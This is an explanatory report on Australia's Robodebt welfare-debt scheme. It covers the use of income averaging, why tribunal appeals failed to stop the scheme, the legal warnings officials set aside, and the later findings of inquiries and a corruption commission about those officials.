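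In the old process, when a payslip was missing, an officer had to look for another source and could average the person's income only when there was none. Under the OCI, DHS no longer had to look, and the person bore the consequences of any gap in the evidence. Meers and colleagues called this decision "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", since officers no longer had to obtain fortnightly payroll data.

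### The redesigns of 2017 and 2018

DHS began changing the system within months of the full rollout. From 20 January 2017, the first letter included the compliance helpline number, as the Ombudsman's office had recommended two weeks earlier. DHS printed the number in bold on the front page, but in February moved it to the back in ordinary type.

In February DHS also worked with the Digital Transformation Agency, the government body responsible for improving online services, and tested a new version with 26 customers. People no longer needed a myGov account to use it. DHS began sending the first letter and first reminder by registered post, and allowed 28 days from receipt. If someone still did not complete the review, it sent another reminder and tried to call them.

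The new version gave staff a larger role. People could call a compliance officer for help, or ask for a reassessment or an internal review by phone. Officers were to take over more of the complex cases and any case where the person disputed the assessment. These changes would probably have spared Ms H some trouble, because she had said from early November that the employment dates were wrong.

People had to contact DHS to get most of this help. DHS did not go back to routinely asking employers for payroll records, and it still averaged income when people didn't respond. The new letters included a debt notice for people who had made no contact. Glenn recommended that DHS explain averaging clearly in its letters and use its legal powers to get income information for people who had tried and failed to get it themselves.

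*Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, a later follow-up by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, includes a DSS policy on section 192, one of the powers officers had used to demand records. So official policy, at least, again included asking third parties for evidence. But after DHS relaunched the scheme as Check and Update Past Income in September 2018, it could still take the main shortcut of raising a debt on averaged income alone. The government did not end that practice until November 2019.

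### Did removing people cause the failure?

There is a good argument that staff checks made a difference. Officers used to obtain the records that showed whether a debt was real, and in the seven cases above, better information reduced or removed the debt, usually after a staff member had looked at it. Automation also let DHS send letters far faster than anyone could check the results. During the manual phase, a person who phoned about the letter at least reached someone who knew how compliance reviews worked.

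Some of those staff could see that the scheme was going wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland until July 2017, later gave evidence to the Royal Commission about the flaws she had seen. According to The Canberra Times, she had warned that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable. In February 2017 she became worried that somebody was misleading Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, about the scheme, and wrote to Campbell directly.

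But the email also suggests that automation was not the decisive change. As quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Taylor told Campbell of "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in how compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts. In August 2015, 18 months before February 2017, the OCI did not yet exist, but officers had just stopped asking employers for pay records.

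Removing people does not seem to have been the main fault, because the manual phase did not go well either. Officers handled about 100,000 cases that year, and when a person did not reply, they averaged that person's income just as the computer later would. They seem to have had little choice, because DHS had told them not to seek the missing records from employers and had a target of 84,000 reviews.

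Staff also had little time to investigate each case. The auditors' figures for 2015–16 work out at about 275 reviews for each full-time member of staff, or more than one every working day.

The Royal Commission asked Elea Wurth, a partner at the consulting firm Deloitte, to study how the scheme worked technically. She found a "relatively basic" automation system that used no artificial intelligence and could not learn from its mistakes, according to The New Daily's *department withheld robodebt advice commonwealth ombudsman* (2023). IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* adds that she found a lack of proper governance, controls and risk management.

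Meers and colleagues wrote that the method of calculating a debt had stayed the same, while the information that went into it was "qualitatively different". This seems right if "the method" means only the arithmetic that turns fortnightly earnings into an overpayment. When the earnings came from payslips, that arithmetic gave a sound answer, and it didn't much matter whether a person or a computer did it. Glenn was satisfied that the OCI could calculate a debt accurately if people entered their real fortnightly earnings.

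Staff checks offer little protection if staff don't look at the evidence. The officer who reviewed Ms H's case on 23 November got it wrong despite having her declaration, bank statements and contract, and even though Centrelink's own records showed when she had left the job. If DHS had put a person in charge of every OCI case and had them approve the averaged figure, it would still have sent out the false debts, only a little more slowly.

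Keeping the old checks, rather than just the staff, would have prevented a large share of the false debts. Officers would have asked employers for the missing fortnightly pay figures and used an average only if they found nothing better. To prevent the remaining false debts, DHS would also have had to drop any case where it had only an average.

DHS could not have kept these checks at anything like the planned scale. Even at the pace of the manual phase, when officers had already stopped writing to employers, 783,000 reviews a year would have required more than 2,800 full-time staff. Getting payroll records for each case would have taken even more staff. Realistically, DHS could have kept the checks only by reviewing far fewer people, and then it would not have made the savings promised in the budget. Because those savings depended on leaving the checks out, it is a little misleading to say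 DHS forgot to build them into the new system.

Officers also lacked the authority to stop the scheme. An officer who received Ms D's payslips could reduce her debt to $332.21, but could not stop the system from averaging the next person's income. Correcting cases one at a time may have made the problem harder to see. DHS told Glenn that complaints came to less than one per cent of OCI letters. Glenn thought the number might be low because staff had resolved many people's problems through reassessments, which DHS did not record as complaints. Ms C's email to the minister does not seem to have counted as a complaint either.

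The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff when designing new programs, set up a process for managers to review and respond to staff feedback, and have senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs. These changes would make it easier for someone like Taylor to be heard, though managers would still decide whether to act. Taylor retired in mid-2017, and DHS continued to use income averaging for more than two years afterwards.

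## Why did appeals and tribunal decisions not stop the scheme?

Anyone who received a Robodebt could challenge it, first inside DHS and then at the AAT. From 2016, AAT members decided hundreds of times that DHS had not proved a debt by averaging someone's income. But each decision corrected only one person's debt, and DHS went on averaging other people's income. Few people outside DHS could see the pattern, because the AAT did not publish decisions from its first tier. DHS did not appeal these losses to the second tier, where the argument would have become public.

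### The review ladder

A dispute could go through five steps. The first was usually a reassessment, in which a compliance officer recalculated the debt using any new information the person had supplied. The second was an internal review by an authorised review officer, a DHS staff member who had not made the original decision.

People had to complete an internal review before the tribunal would hear their case, according to Terry Carney's published lecture *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026). Carney is an emeritus law professor at the University of Sydney who sat part-time on the federal tribunal for social security cases for nearly forty years. He wrote some of its most important decisions on Robodebt, so he knows the subject very well but isn't neutral.

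At the first tier of the AAT, a tribunal member looked at the case afresh in a private hearing, including evidence DHS had never seen. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* describes the current first tier, which keeps many features of the old one. Usually only the person appealing takes part, so nobody from the department has to defend the debt to the member. At the second tier the department usually does take part, and the tribunal may try mediation before holding a hearing.

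The last step was the Federal Court, which could rule on whether DHS had acted lawfully but would rarely work out the correct debt itself.

| Step | Who could start it | Cost of applying | How long it took | Effect on other people's debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessment | The person | Free | 11 weeks for Ms H | None |
| Internal review | The person | Free | No fixed time | None |
| AAT first tier | The person | Free | Median of 16 weeks in 2023–24, both tiers together | None, and the decision was private |
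| AAT second tier | The person or the department | Free | As above | Not binding, but the decision was public |
| Federal Court | The person or the department | Court fees, and perhaps the other side's legal costs | No fixed time | A ruling on the law applied to similar cases |

The 16-week figure comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). It covers all Services Australia cases at the tribunal, including child support, so it is only a rough guide to how long a Robodebt appeal took in 2017. Any reassessment and internal review before the appeal would have added weeks or months.

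Internal reviews could drag on because the law set no deadline. In 2025 the Administrative Review Council was still asking whether the law should set deadlines for requesting and deciding reviews.

Disputing a debt did not reliably stop DHS from collecting it. A debt collector asked Ms H for the full amount a month after she first requested a reassessment. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovery while someone is disputing a debt, unless the law expressly allows it.

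### How many people appealed?

In his lecture, Carney counted 794,000 Robodebts against 526,000 people. That number of people is well above the usual figure of more than 400,000, possibly because it includes people whose debts did not depend on averaging. His total works out to about 180,000 debts a year from July 2015 to November 2019.

Carney also gave a peak of 20,000 debts a week, but that figure probably counts the first letters sent to people, so the yearly average is safer to compare with appeals.

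Robodebt appeals had no label at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, so the Royal Commission's staff had to identify them from the decisions. They found 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the Department of Human Services had used income averaging. In another 114 decisions the tribunal accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The yearly rates below are calculated as if these decisions covered the four years from 2016 to 2019.

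| | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebts raised | 794,000 | About 180,000 |
| Internal reviews of Robodebts | No known total | Unknown |
| AAT decisions on averaging | 545 | About 136 |
| Those that rejected the averaged debt | 431 | About 108 |
| Those that accepted averaging | 114 | About 29 |

In four years, the AAT ruled on roughly as many averaged debts as DHS raised in a day. Carney put the share of Robodebts that reached the tribunal at one in 2,000, while the two counts in the table give about one in 1,460.

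DHS does not seem to have published the number of internal reviews of Robodebts. Without it, there is no way to know how many people gave up after an internal review and how many never asked for one.

People who reached the AAT usually won. It rejected the averaged debt in 79 per cent of the 545 decisions, the closest available figure to the share set aside. For Centrelink debts of all kinds, Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* reported that the AAT had set aside 960 decisions and varied 132, out of 2,699 appeals lodged from March 2016. Together, those outcomes make up about 40 per cent.

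The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Some of the 2,699 appeals may still have been waiting for a decision, and the AAT could also set aside a correct debt because repaying it would cause serious hardship. The 79 per cent is also not a measure of how many Robodebts in general were wrong, since people with good cases were presumably more likely to persist. Still, DHS was losing about four out of five cases on averaging, too many to reasonably dismiss as a few odd decisions.

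### Why so few people got that far

Some people never knew there was anything to appeal. In slides from a talk, Carney (2020) put the number of people who had not responded to Robodebt letters at about 70,000. Others could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, as Amy Schneider pointed out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Schneider works for Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres that specialise in social security.

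Those who did open the letters often could not tell what was wrong. According to Schneider, the letters did not explain why or how the debt had arisen. People might see that their annual income was correct and assume the debt was too. They could not object to averaging unless they found out that DHS had used it.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could review a decision to raise a debt, but not a letter about a discrepancy or the Department of Human Services' choice of whom to investigate. By the time someone could appeal, the debt was already on their record and the department could start recovering it.

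By law, DHS had to prove the debt, so people did not need old payslips to win. Few would have known this, and Centrelink staff did not act as if it were true. Schneider noted evidence to the Royal Commission that Centrelink had refused to review debts unless people provided payslips or bank statements. Carney said in a press report carried by the AI Incident Database that Centrelink also relied on averages in internal reviews. A person with no records could therefore wait months for an internal review and be given the same averaged debt again.

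People who did find their payslips often had no reason to go further. DHS would recalculate the debt from the real figures. It did this for Ms D, and the legal question about averaging no longer arose in her case. This was good for her, but it meant DHS settled many of the clearest errors before a tribunal member saw them.

Even asking for a review took persistence, as Ms M had found. Schneider added that DHS had hired short-term staff who lacked the knowledge to handle the inquiries. The public administration scholar Don Moynihan wrote in his essay *Robodebt* that the burdens fell disproportionately on the people with the fewest resources. These people were also the least able to keep a dispute going.

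Shame and fear probably kept others from disputing their debts. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia avoid language that reinforces the stigma and shame of receiving benefits. Some people felt so pressured to pay that they borrowed the money or withdrew it from their superannuation, Australia's compulsory retirement savings. Private debt collectors had an incentive to mention Centrelink's enforcement powers. Complaining in public was also risky. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the government's 2017 media campaign singled out recipients who had complained.

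Most people at the tribunal have no lawyer. A lawyer could have told people that the burden of proof was on DHS, but the average debt in the pilots was $2,546, and it makes little sense to pay a private lawyer to fight a debt of that size. Legal aid commissions and community legal centres provided free help, and the Royal Commission recommended that the government take their work during Robodebt into account when it next considered their funding.

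When people managed to appeal, the AAT usually found that DHS hadn't shown they owed the money. This suggests that the small number of appeals wasn't a sign that people accepted their debts, though DHS could easily have read it that way.

### What happened when DHS lost

An AAT decision was binding only in the case being decided. If the tribunal set aside an averaged debt, DHS had to comply for that person but did not have to apply the same reasoning to anyone else.

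People who won had no reason to appeal, so only the department could take their cases to the second tier. The Goulburn Post reported that Carney told the Royal Commission that, throughout his time on the tribunal, DHS had commonly "rapidly appealed" when a decision threatened a major government policy. But it never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was not legally enforceable.

For a department that wanted to keep averaging incomes, accepting a tribunal loss was safer than appealing. By not appealing, DHS gave up one debt, usually of a few thousand dollars. Losing an appeal would have produced a public decision against the method behind a measure that the government expected to save $1.5 billion. Journalists could have reported the decision, and lawyers could have used it for other clients. Even a win would have drawn attention to how DHS calculated the debts.

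Carney said the department had deliberately avoided appeals to keep the decisions out of public view. The Canberra Times quoted the Royal Commission as finding that the effect was to leave DSS "shielded from the adverse publicity which would certainly have followed". The commission added that the public would have learned what the decisions said and how many there were.

The secrecy also hurt people who were still appealing. Someone preparing for a hearing in 2018 could not look up the earlier decisions that had rejected averaging, and neither could a community lawyer advising her. She had to make the argument from scratch or hope that the tribunal member already knew it.

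This may help to explain the 114 decisions in which the tribunal accepted averaging. Holmes found that it had done so without considering the relevant parts of the Act or the legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. People who lost these cases could have appealed to the second tier themselves, but they would have needed to spot a legal error that the tribunal member had missed, usually without a lawyer.

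DHS could cite those 114 decisions in support of its position, but the tribunal's conflicting decisions about a method that affected hundreds of thousands of people gave the department good reason to get a clear ruling. Murphy made a similar point when he approved the class-action settlement, in a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman later quoted. He thought the Commonwealth could have avoided the hardship and distress by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

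The tax office, which also faced large numbers of tribunal cases, already did something similar through its long-running formal program of test cases. DHS had plenty of suitable cases to choose from.

### Terry Carney's decisions

Carney was worried when he read about the planned scheme in the budget papers. In March 2017 he decided his first Robodebt appeal and found that DHS could not lawfully raise a debt in this way. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

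He gave two main reasons. First, recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt. The department had to establish the debt, and it had powers to get the evidence. Second, he found that, as a matter of simple mathematics, an average lacked "sufficient strength of evidence" to show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. In his later lecture he added that DHS had failed to apply the correct standard of proof.

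This reasoning applied to every debt for which DHS had only an annual total, not just to the debts of people who had appealed. Anyone at DHS who read it should have been able to see this at once.

Carney thought the AAT should set averaged debts aside and send them back to Centrelink to recalculate, because the person might still have been overpaid, usually by less than the averaged amount. DHS could therefore have followed his decisions and still recovered any debts that it could prove from fortnightly earnings.

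The Royal Commission treated an AAT decision of 8 March 2017, which appears to be Carney's first, as significant for Robodebts in general. The Attorney-General's Department summarised the decision as finding that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence for the calculation, and DHS did not appeal.

In September 2017, Carney received an email telling him that his appointment to the AAT would not continue. The timing made people suspicious, but Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the decision was part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny of the scheme.

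Carney told The Canberra Times that he was "actually pleased" not to have stayed on. If he had, he would probably not have resigned to speak publicly until March or April the following year. So the public did not hear about these cases from him either while he was deciding them.

A Senate committee had recommended that Centrelink resume responsibility for getting the information needed to calculate debts. In a 2018 law journal article, Carney replied that the responsibility had always legally been Centrelink's, according to the abstract on barnoldlaw (2018). He wrote that the illegality had continued "unchecked for 18 months" despite first-tier decisions against it.

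Carney also argued that Centrelink's use of averages in internal reviews and at the AAT "arguably breaches" the government's model litigant policy, which requires agencies to act fairly in legal disputes and not to use litigation to oppress citizens. He cited a recent Federal Court case to suggest that officials who breached the policy could face professional misconduct proceedings, or even contempt or criminal sanctions.

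The article seems to have had more effect than the five decisions. Its reasoning was largely the same, but unlike the decisions, it was public. Together with another AAT decision against averaging, it led DSS to seek advice from a private law firm.

### The department's reasons

Elizabeth Bundy was well placed to notice that averaging had a legal problem. In 2017 she ran DHS's internal reviews of welfare decisions and, as National Manager of Appeals, was responsible for its response to the tribunal.

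Bundy admitted to the Royal Commission in January 2023 that she had never read the key 2017 ruling. She said there were about 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, too many for 400 staff to read them all (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Staff had other work and may not have been able to study every decision, but DHS only needed someone to pick out those that raised a general legal problem and make sure senior officials read them.

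Someone at DHS was already keeping track of tribunal decisions on the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* lists a document called "OCI AAT Case Summaries" and several copies of an email with the subject line "A third 'Set Aside' OCI case at AAT1 Level (now there's a fourth!)", where "AAT1" means the tribunal's first tier. The Royal Commission inferred that the significance of the March 2017 decision and the others in the summaries was obvious to Bundy. It thought that someone in her job might have been expected to read the decision and work out its implications, with legal advice if necessary.

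*Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Bundy also described a view within DHS that staff could rely on tax office data when they could not contact an employer. This sounds like the old last-resort guideline, but it was a poor defence of the scheme because DHS no longer asked employers for pay records. Bundy agreed that averaging could produce inaccurate figures.

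Bundy also conceded that by not appealing the March 2017 decision, DHS had in effect admitted that the decision was correct. That is hard to reconcile with using the same method in later cases.

The Royal Commission found that the Department of Human Services had "felt free to reject the reasoning" in Administrative Appeals Tribunal decisions. It also found that neither that department nor the Department of Social Services had a system for reviewing the decisions, following the legal principles in them, or raising important cases with senior officers. The departments had no general arrangement for sharing information about the decisions with each other.

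The lack of a system explains how a senior official could have missed a decision, but not why the officials who had read the decisions and were counting them did not get averaging stopped.

Other agencies had similar habits. In 2024 the Ombudsman's office examined four agencies, including Services Australia, and found that some left tribunal decisions to relatively junior in-house lawyers and applied each decision only to its own case. Services Australia still had no agency-wide plan for learning from the tribunal cases it lost.

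In her preface to the Royal Commission's report, Holmes named the AAT among the checks and balances that had failed to hinder the scheme. That describes the outcome fairly but is a little hard on the tribunal's members, because most of their decisions on averaging went against DHS and they had no power to make DHS apply those decisions to other people.

### Would faster reviews, or more of them, have helped?

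Faster reviews would have helped the people who asked for them. Ms H would have been much better off if DHS had reduced her debt to zero in two days instead of eleven weeks. But even if the AAT had decided all 545 cases on the day people lodged them, DHS would have had to correct only the debts in those cases.

More appeals would have helped more people, but still only a small fraction of those affected. With twenty times as many decisions, the AAT would have ruled on 10,900 averaged debts. If it had rejected 79 per cent of them, DHS would have had to correct about 8,600 debts, or a little over one per cent of the total.

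The tribunal could not have handled many more than that on top of its normal work. In the 11 months to the end of May 2024, it finalised 10,682 cases involving Services Australia, including child support and parental leave. If one in ten Robodebts had led to an appeal, the AAT would have received about 18,000 extra cases a year, all raising essentially the same question.

Carney compared this approach to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's popgun.

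More appeals might have ended the scheme earlier by putting political pressure on the government. Thousands of losses a year would have taken up DHS staff time and money and been much harder to keep quiet, and ministers might have started asking why the department kept losing. But that pressure would have depended on thousands of people with little money each fighting their own case.

If DHS had acted on the AAT's decision of 8 March 2017 and stopped averaging that month, it would have prevented most of the false debts that came later and could have started checking the earlier ones. The Employment Income Confirmation phase was less than four weeks old at the time, and most of the scheme's reviews were still to come.

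Even if DHS honestly believed that Carney was wrong, it could have stopped raising new averaged debts while it appealed. The appeal would have taken months, and perhaps a year or more if the case had gone on to the Federal Court, but it would probably have produced an answer well before November 2019.

### Algorithmic grey holes

Carney and Georgia van Toorn, who researches automation in social services, have written about "algorithmic grey holes". In his lecture, Carney described grey holes as decision-making spaces "effectively beyond external review and accountability". A person may have a right of appeal that gives them no practical way to challenge what went wrong.

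Their paper was about the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with disability, and not about Robodebt. Carney used the term when discussing an abandoned government plan for outside assessors to use standard assessment tools, which he considered ill-suited to the task. Under such a system, a person might be able to appeal against their final budget but find it hard to challenge the tool that shaped it.

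People with Robodebts had a right of appeal, but it did not let them correct the system. They could appeal against a debt produced by the computer's income-averaging rule, but not against the rule itself or DHS's selection of people for review. On paper, their appeal rights were good: after an internal review, they had access to two free tiers of independent review and then a court.

Averaging was simple arithmetic, and tribunal members who looked at it could see what DHS had done and usually rejected it. The scheme escaped accountability mainly because the AAT kept these rulings private and DHS neither appealed them nor changed its method. Officials made those choices, so the word "algorithmic" is misleading if it suggests that the technology was responsible.

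## Why did the scheme continue despite warnings, and who was held responsible?

Lawyers at DSS warned that averaging was unlawful in 2014, before either the scheme or the tribunal rulings of 2017. Over the next four years the problem came up again in budget negotiations, in the press, in an Ombudsman's investigation, in a Senate inquiry and in advice from a private law firm. Each time, officials either accepted an argument that there was no longer a problem or failed to tell someone who could have stopped the scheme. A judge and three commissions later reached different conclusions about who was to blame, partly because they had different evidence and partly because corruption is much harder to prove than a blunder.

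### The 2014 advice and the cabinet proposal

In late 2014, DSS lawyers advised that DHS's plan to calculate entitlements from averaged income might not be consistent with social security legislation. In its March 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission traced what officials did with this advice. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the investigation and made the findings.

DSS told DHS in January 2015 that the plan could not go ahead without a change in the law, and DHS at first seemed prepared to accept this. Officials repeated the warning in the minute that Morrison signed on 20 February. Holmes found that the minute described averaging as inconsistent with social security policy, in need of legislation, and likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. Morrison agreed to a recommendation that the two departments develop a package of policy and legislative changes for him.

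New legislation would have had to pass the Senate, where the government did not have a majority. Malisa Golightly, the DHS deputy secretary in charge of the proposal, told Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, that Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation. Kilgour found no evidence that Morrison had expressed this preference and accepted his denial. She thought it more likely that senior officials generally believed a measure had less chance of going ahead if it needed a new law.

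On 26 February Wilson gave Golightly what she called DSS's "bottom line": without legislation, DHS could not change the way it calculated income. The next day Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for compliance, met two DSS managers, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride. He later said he had told them more than once that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had a colleague rewrite the budget proposal. The new version no longer mentioned averaging and included the assurance that "this new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Kilgour found that these changes were cosmetic, because DHS still intended to average the income of anyone who did not reply.

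Kimber, McBride and their colleagues do not seem to have been reassured for long, as they kept warning DHS until about 24 March that the proposal needed legislation. Then they, or someone more senior at DSS, accepted or went along with DHS's argument. DHS argued that its officers had always averaged income when they could find no better evidence, so it could do the same when someone failed to respond, provided the person had first had a chance to dispute the debt.

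This argument left out the work officers used to do before averaging, such as asking employers for payroll records. It also didn't address the 2014 legal advice, and DSS dropped its objection without seeking further advice.

Cabinet's spending committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015 as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. Holmes found that the proposal disclosed neither the use of averaging nor the legal obstacle, so a minister who relied on it alone would have had no reason to object.

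The budget rules made this omission easier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful. Departments would have to attach any legal advice on the question and say whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law practice, had reviewed and agreed with it. Under the recommended rules, DHS and DSS would have had to show cabinet the 2014 advice or openly break the rules.

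DHS had a strong reason to keep averaging income because the promised savings depended on leaving out the old checks. Kilgour found that DHS could not have reached its $1.2 billion estimate any other way.

### Complaints, and a second piece of advice

Some officials did not pass on the warnings they received. In July 2015, DHS staff drafted a briefing to tell their secretary, Kathryn Campbell, that DHS had used matched tax data to raise debts against people in the pilot who had not responded. Golightly decided not to send Campbell the briefing.

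When the government extended the scheme in December 2015, Kimber asked Wilson whether DSS should raise concerns with the minister. She said it should not, because "the Government wants to do it". Wilson said at the National Anti-Corruption Commission's hearings that she had not taken his concerns on board, and that it was "pretty confronting" to recognise this now.

In February 2016 Wilson reviewed a briefing for the Minister for Social Services that included DHS's description of how the scheme worked. Kilgour thought it left no doubt that DHS was using averaged income. Wilson said she had dealt with it quickly, checking whether it gave the minister the information he wanted and correcting a few small errors.

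By the end of 2016 the complaints were public, and critics were suggesting that averaging might be unlawful. When DHS paused the OCI in January 2017, it used the time to improve people's experience of the system but did not reconsider the legal basis of the debts. It answered the legal criticism by repeating its 2015 argument that averaging was a last resort.

On 15 January 2017, DHS staff told Wilson in a teleconference that they were averaging the income of people who did not reply. She asked for legal advice on whether DHS could average income as a last resort. She received the advice on 24 January and, by her account, it settled her concerns.

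Holmes found that the 2017 advice was incorrect and was influenced by pressure on the lawyer who gave it. DSS now had advice from 2014 that cast doubt on averaging and advice from 2017 that it could use to defend the practice.

### What DSS told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office began its investigation in early 2017. DSS and DHS officials met its staff on 16 January to discuss what the investigation would cover. Wilson explained the system from a script DHS had written and did not mention the 2014 advice.

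On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging income to calculate overpayments. Two officials preparing the reply thought at first that the request covered only averaging as a last resort, which would have excluded the 2014 advice. The department's lawyers disagreed, and the officials gave way. At 11 am on 23 February, one of them circulated a draft reply that referred to both pieces of advice. At 4.10 pm, Wilson approved a version by email, writing "Fine to go". Eleven minutes later DSS sent the Ombudsman's office a reply that mentioned only the 2017 advice.

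The office wrote back the next day and asked specifically for DSS's advice about the need for legislation, along with any related notes, documents or emails. This time DSS sent the 2014 advice, but it left out the original instructions to the lawyers, which described the plan they had been asked to consider, and added a misleading explanation.

In the explanation, dated 1 March, DSS claimed that DHS had taken its concerns into account and adjusted the process, and that legislation was therefore no longer necessary. It said the "key difference" was that DHS now used averaging only after trying to get information from the person. Kilgour found this false. Under the plan the lawyers had considered in 2014, people would also have had a chance to respond before DHS averaged their income.

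The first draft of DSS's explanation was more candid than the final version. The official who wrote it acknowledged that it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the plan in 2014 or DHS had later changed it. DSS staff then replaced this acknowledgement with a claim that made the 2014 advice look irrelevant.

DSS misled the Ombudsman's office, but his staff found the legal problem before his report was published. Kilgour described an appendix to a draft of the report, dated 10 March 2017, in which they set out how averaging worked and concluded that the legislation did not authorise it. Someone removed the appendix from the published version, and Kilgour noted that nobody had explained why.

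In April, Glenn published his recommendations for clearer letters and better evidence, but he did not recommend that DHS stop averaging. According to Kilgour's summary, the Ombudsman found that the OCI met legislative and policy requirements. DHS could now answer its critics by pointing to an independent investigation.

DSS's reply may still have mattered, because it gave the Ombudsman a reason to disregard the department's earlier advice. His office depended on the departments to search their files and hand over what they found. To make it harder to withhold documents, Holmes recommended that the law require departmental heads and staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. She also recommended that departments' lawyers oversee their responses, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with them. These measures would have made DSS's conduct riskier but would not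 have put the appendix back in the report.

Whether anyone at DHS also deliberately kept information from the Ombudsman is disputed. Holmes found that in January 2017 Campbell had told staff to stop responding to a request for legal advice, to prevent the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful. DHS had also hired PwC, a consulting firm, to help fix the scheme's operational problems. Holmes similarly found that in about June 2017 Campbell told a PwC employee not to provide the firm's written report, although it was largely complete and DHS went on to pay the rest of the fee.

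Kilgour later concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. During the investigation, Kilgour required PwC to produce any record of an instruction from DHS not to complete the report. PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction.

### A Senate inquiry and an unfinished draft

The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee also investigated the scheme in 2017. In June it recommended that the government suspend the OCI until it had fixed the system's unfairness to recipients. The committee had no power to order DHS to stop, and the department kept averaging income under the scheme's new name. When the committee opened a second inquiry in 2019 and asked for the government's legal advice, the government refused to provide it.

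The clearest outside warning came from Clayton Utz, the private law firm that DSS consulted after Carney's 2018 article. In August that year, the firm sent DSS draft advice concluding that social security law did not allow DHS to determine a debt by averaging annual income without other evidence. DSS never had the advice finalised.

Because the legal advice was only a draft, officials could treat the question as still open even though the lawyers had answered it, and nothing obliged them to ask for a final version. Holmes recommended that both departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. She also recommended that their formal agreement require them to share legal advice wherever their work overlapped.

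That year, Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as DHS secretary, repeatedly asked the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, about complaints that the scheme was unlawful. DHS nevertheless kept averaging income until after the Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019, 13 months after the Clayton Utz draft.

By 2018, admitting the mistake had become much more expensive. In 2015, it would have cost DHS only its projected savings. DHS had since raised a very large number of debts on the same basis, and if new debts were unlawful, so were many that people had already paid. This probably made officials less willing to ask for a definite answer on whether the debts were lawful, even though they had more reason to ask.

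### A stuff-up or a conspiracy?

Justice Murphy was the first judge to comment in detail on responsibility, when he approved the class-action settlement in June 2021. He called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He thought it should have been obvious to the senior public servants in charge, and to whichever minister was responsible at the time, that many people on benefits did not have a steady income.

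But he distinguished between what officials should have known and what they actually knew. He saw little in the material before him to show that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he recalled the saying that one should usually assume a stuff-up rather than a conspiracy.

The judge made this remark while deciding whether a settlement was fair, and one consideration was how hard it would be for the applicants to prove actual knowledge. The case had settled before trial, so no witness had faced cross-examination about the 2014 advice. He had not cleared everyone involved, though people sometimes quote the remark as if he had.

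Holmes had far more evidence. Her Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth and heard from 115 witnesses, according to the report published by the Tasmanian Times. She found that officials had known about the legal problem from the beginning and that some had deliberately concealed it.

She put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later investigations. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, she recommended investigations by the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a legal professional body, the heads of departments and the public service's oversight agency. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Her findings on the six became public only when Kilgour quoted them in 2026.

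| Person and role at the time | Holmes's sealed findings, 2023 | Kilgour's conclusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Engaged in deliberate conduct designed to mislead cabinet's spending committee | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading DSS officers; not satisfied that he intended to mislead the committee |
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman |
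| Catherine Halbert, DSS group manager | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Dishonestly failed to give proper legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS secretary | Was knowingly involved in misleading the committee, and acted to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
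| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | The evidence raised the question whether he knew the cabinet proposal was misleading or dishonestly avoided finding out | No corrupt conduct |

To refer someone, Holmes only had to consider that the information might raise a corruption issue. The other body then had to decide whether there had been corruption. But Holmes also reached firm conclusions about most of the six, and Kilgour disagreed with her on several points after looking at much the same documents.

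### The misconduct findings of 2024

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal public service, investigated whether officials had breached the service's Code of Conduct. The code requires care and diligence as well as honesty, so an official can breach it without intending to deceive anyone. In September 2024 the commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had breached the code 97 times in total. Two of the 12 had been secretaries of DHS.

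These findings do not conflict with the later decision to clear most of the people referred for corruption. A senior official who fails to ask an obvious question about a program's legality may breach the code, but the failure is corrupt only if it is dishonest or breaches public trust.

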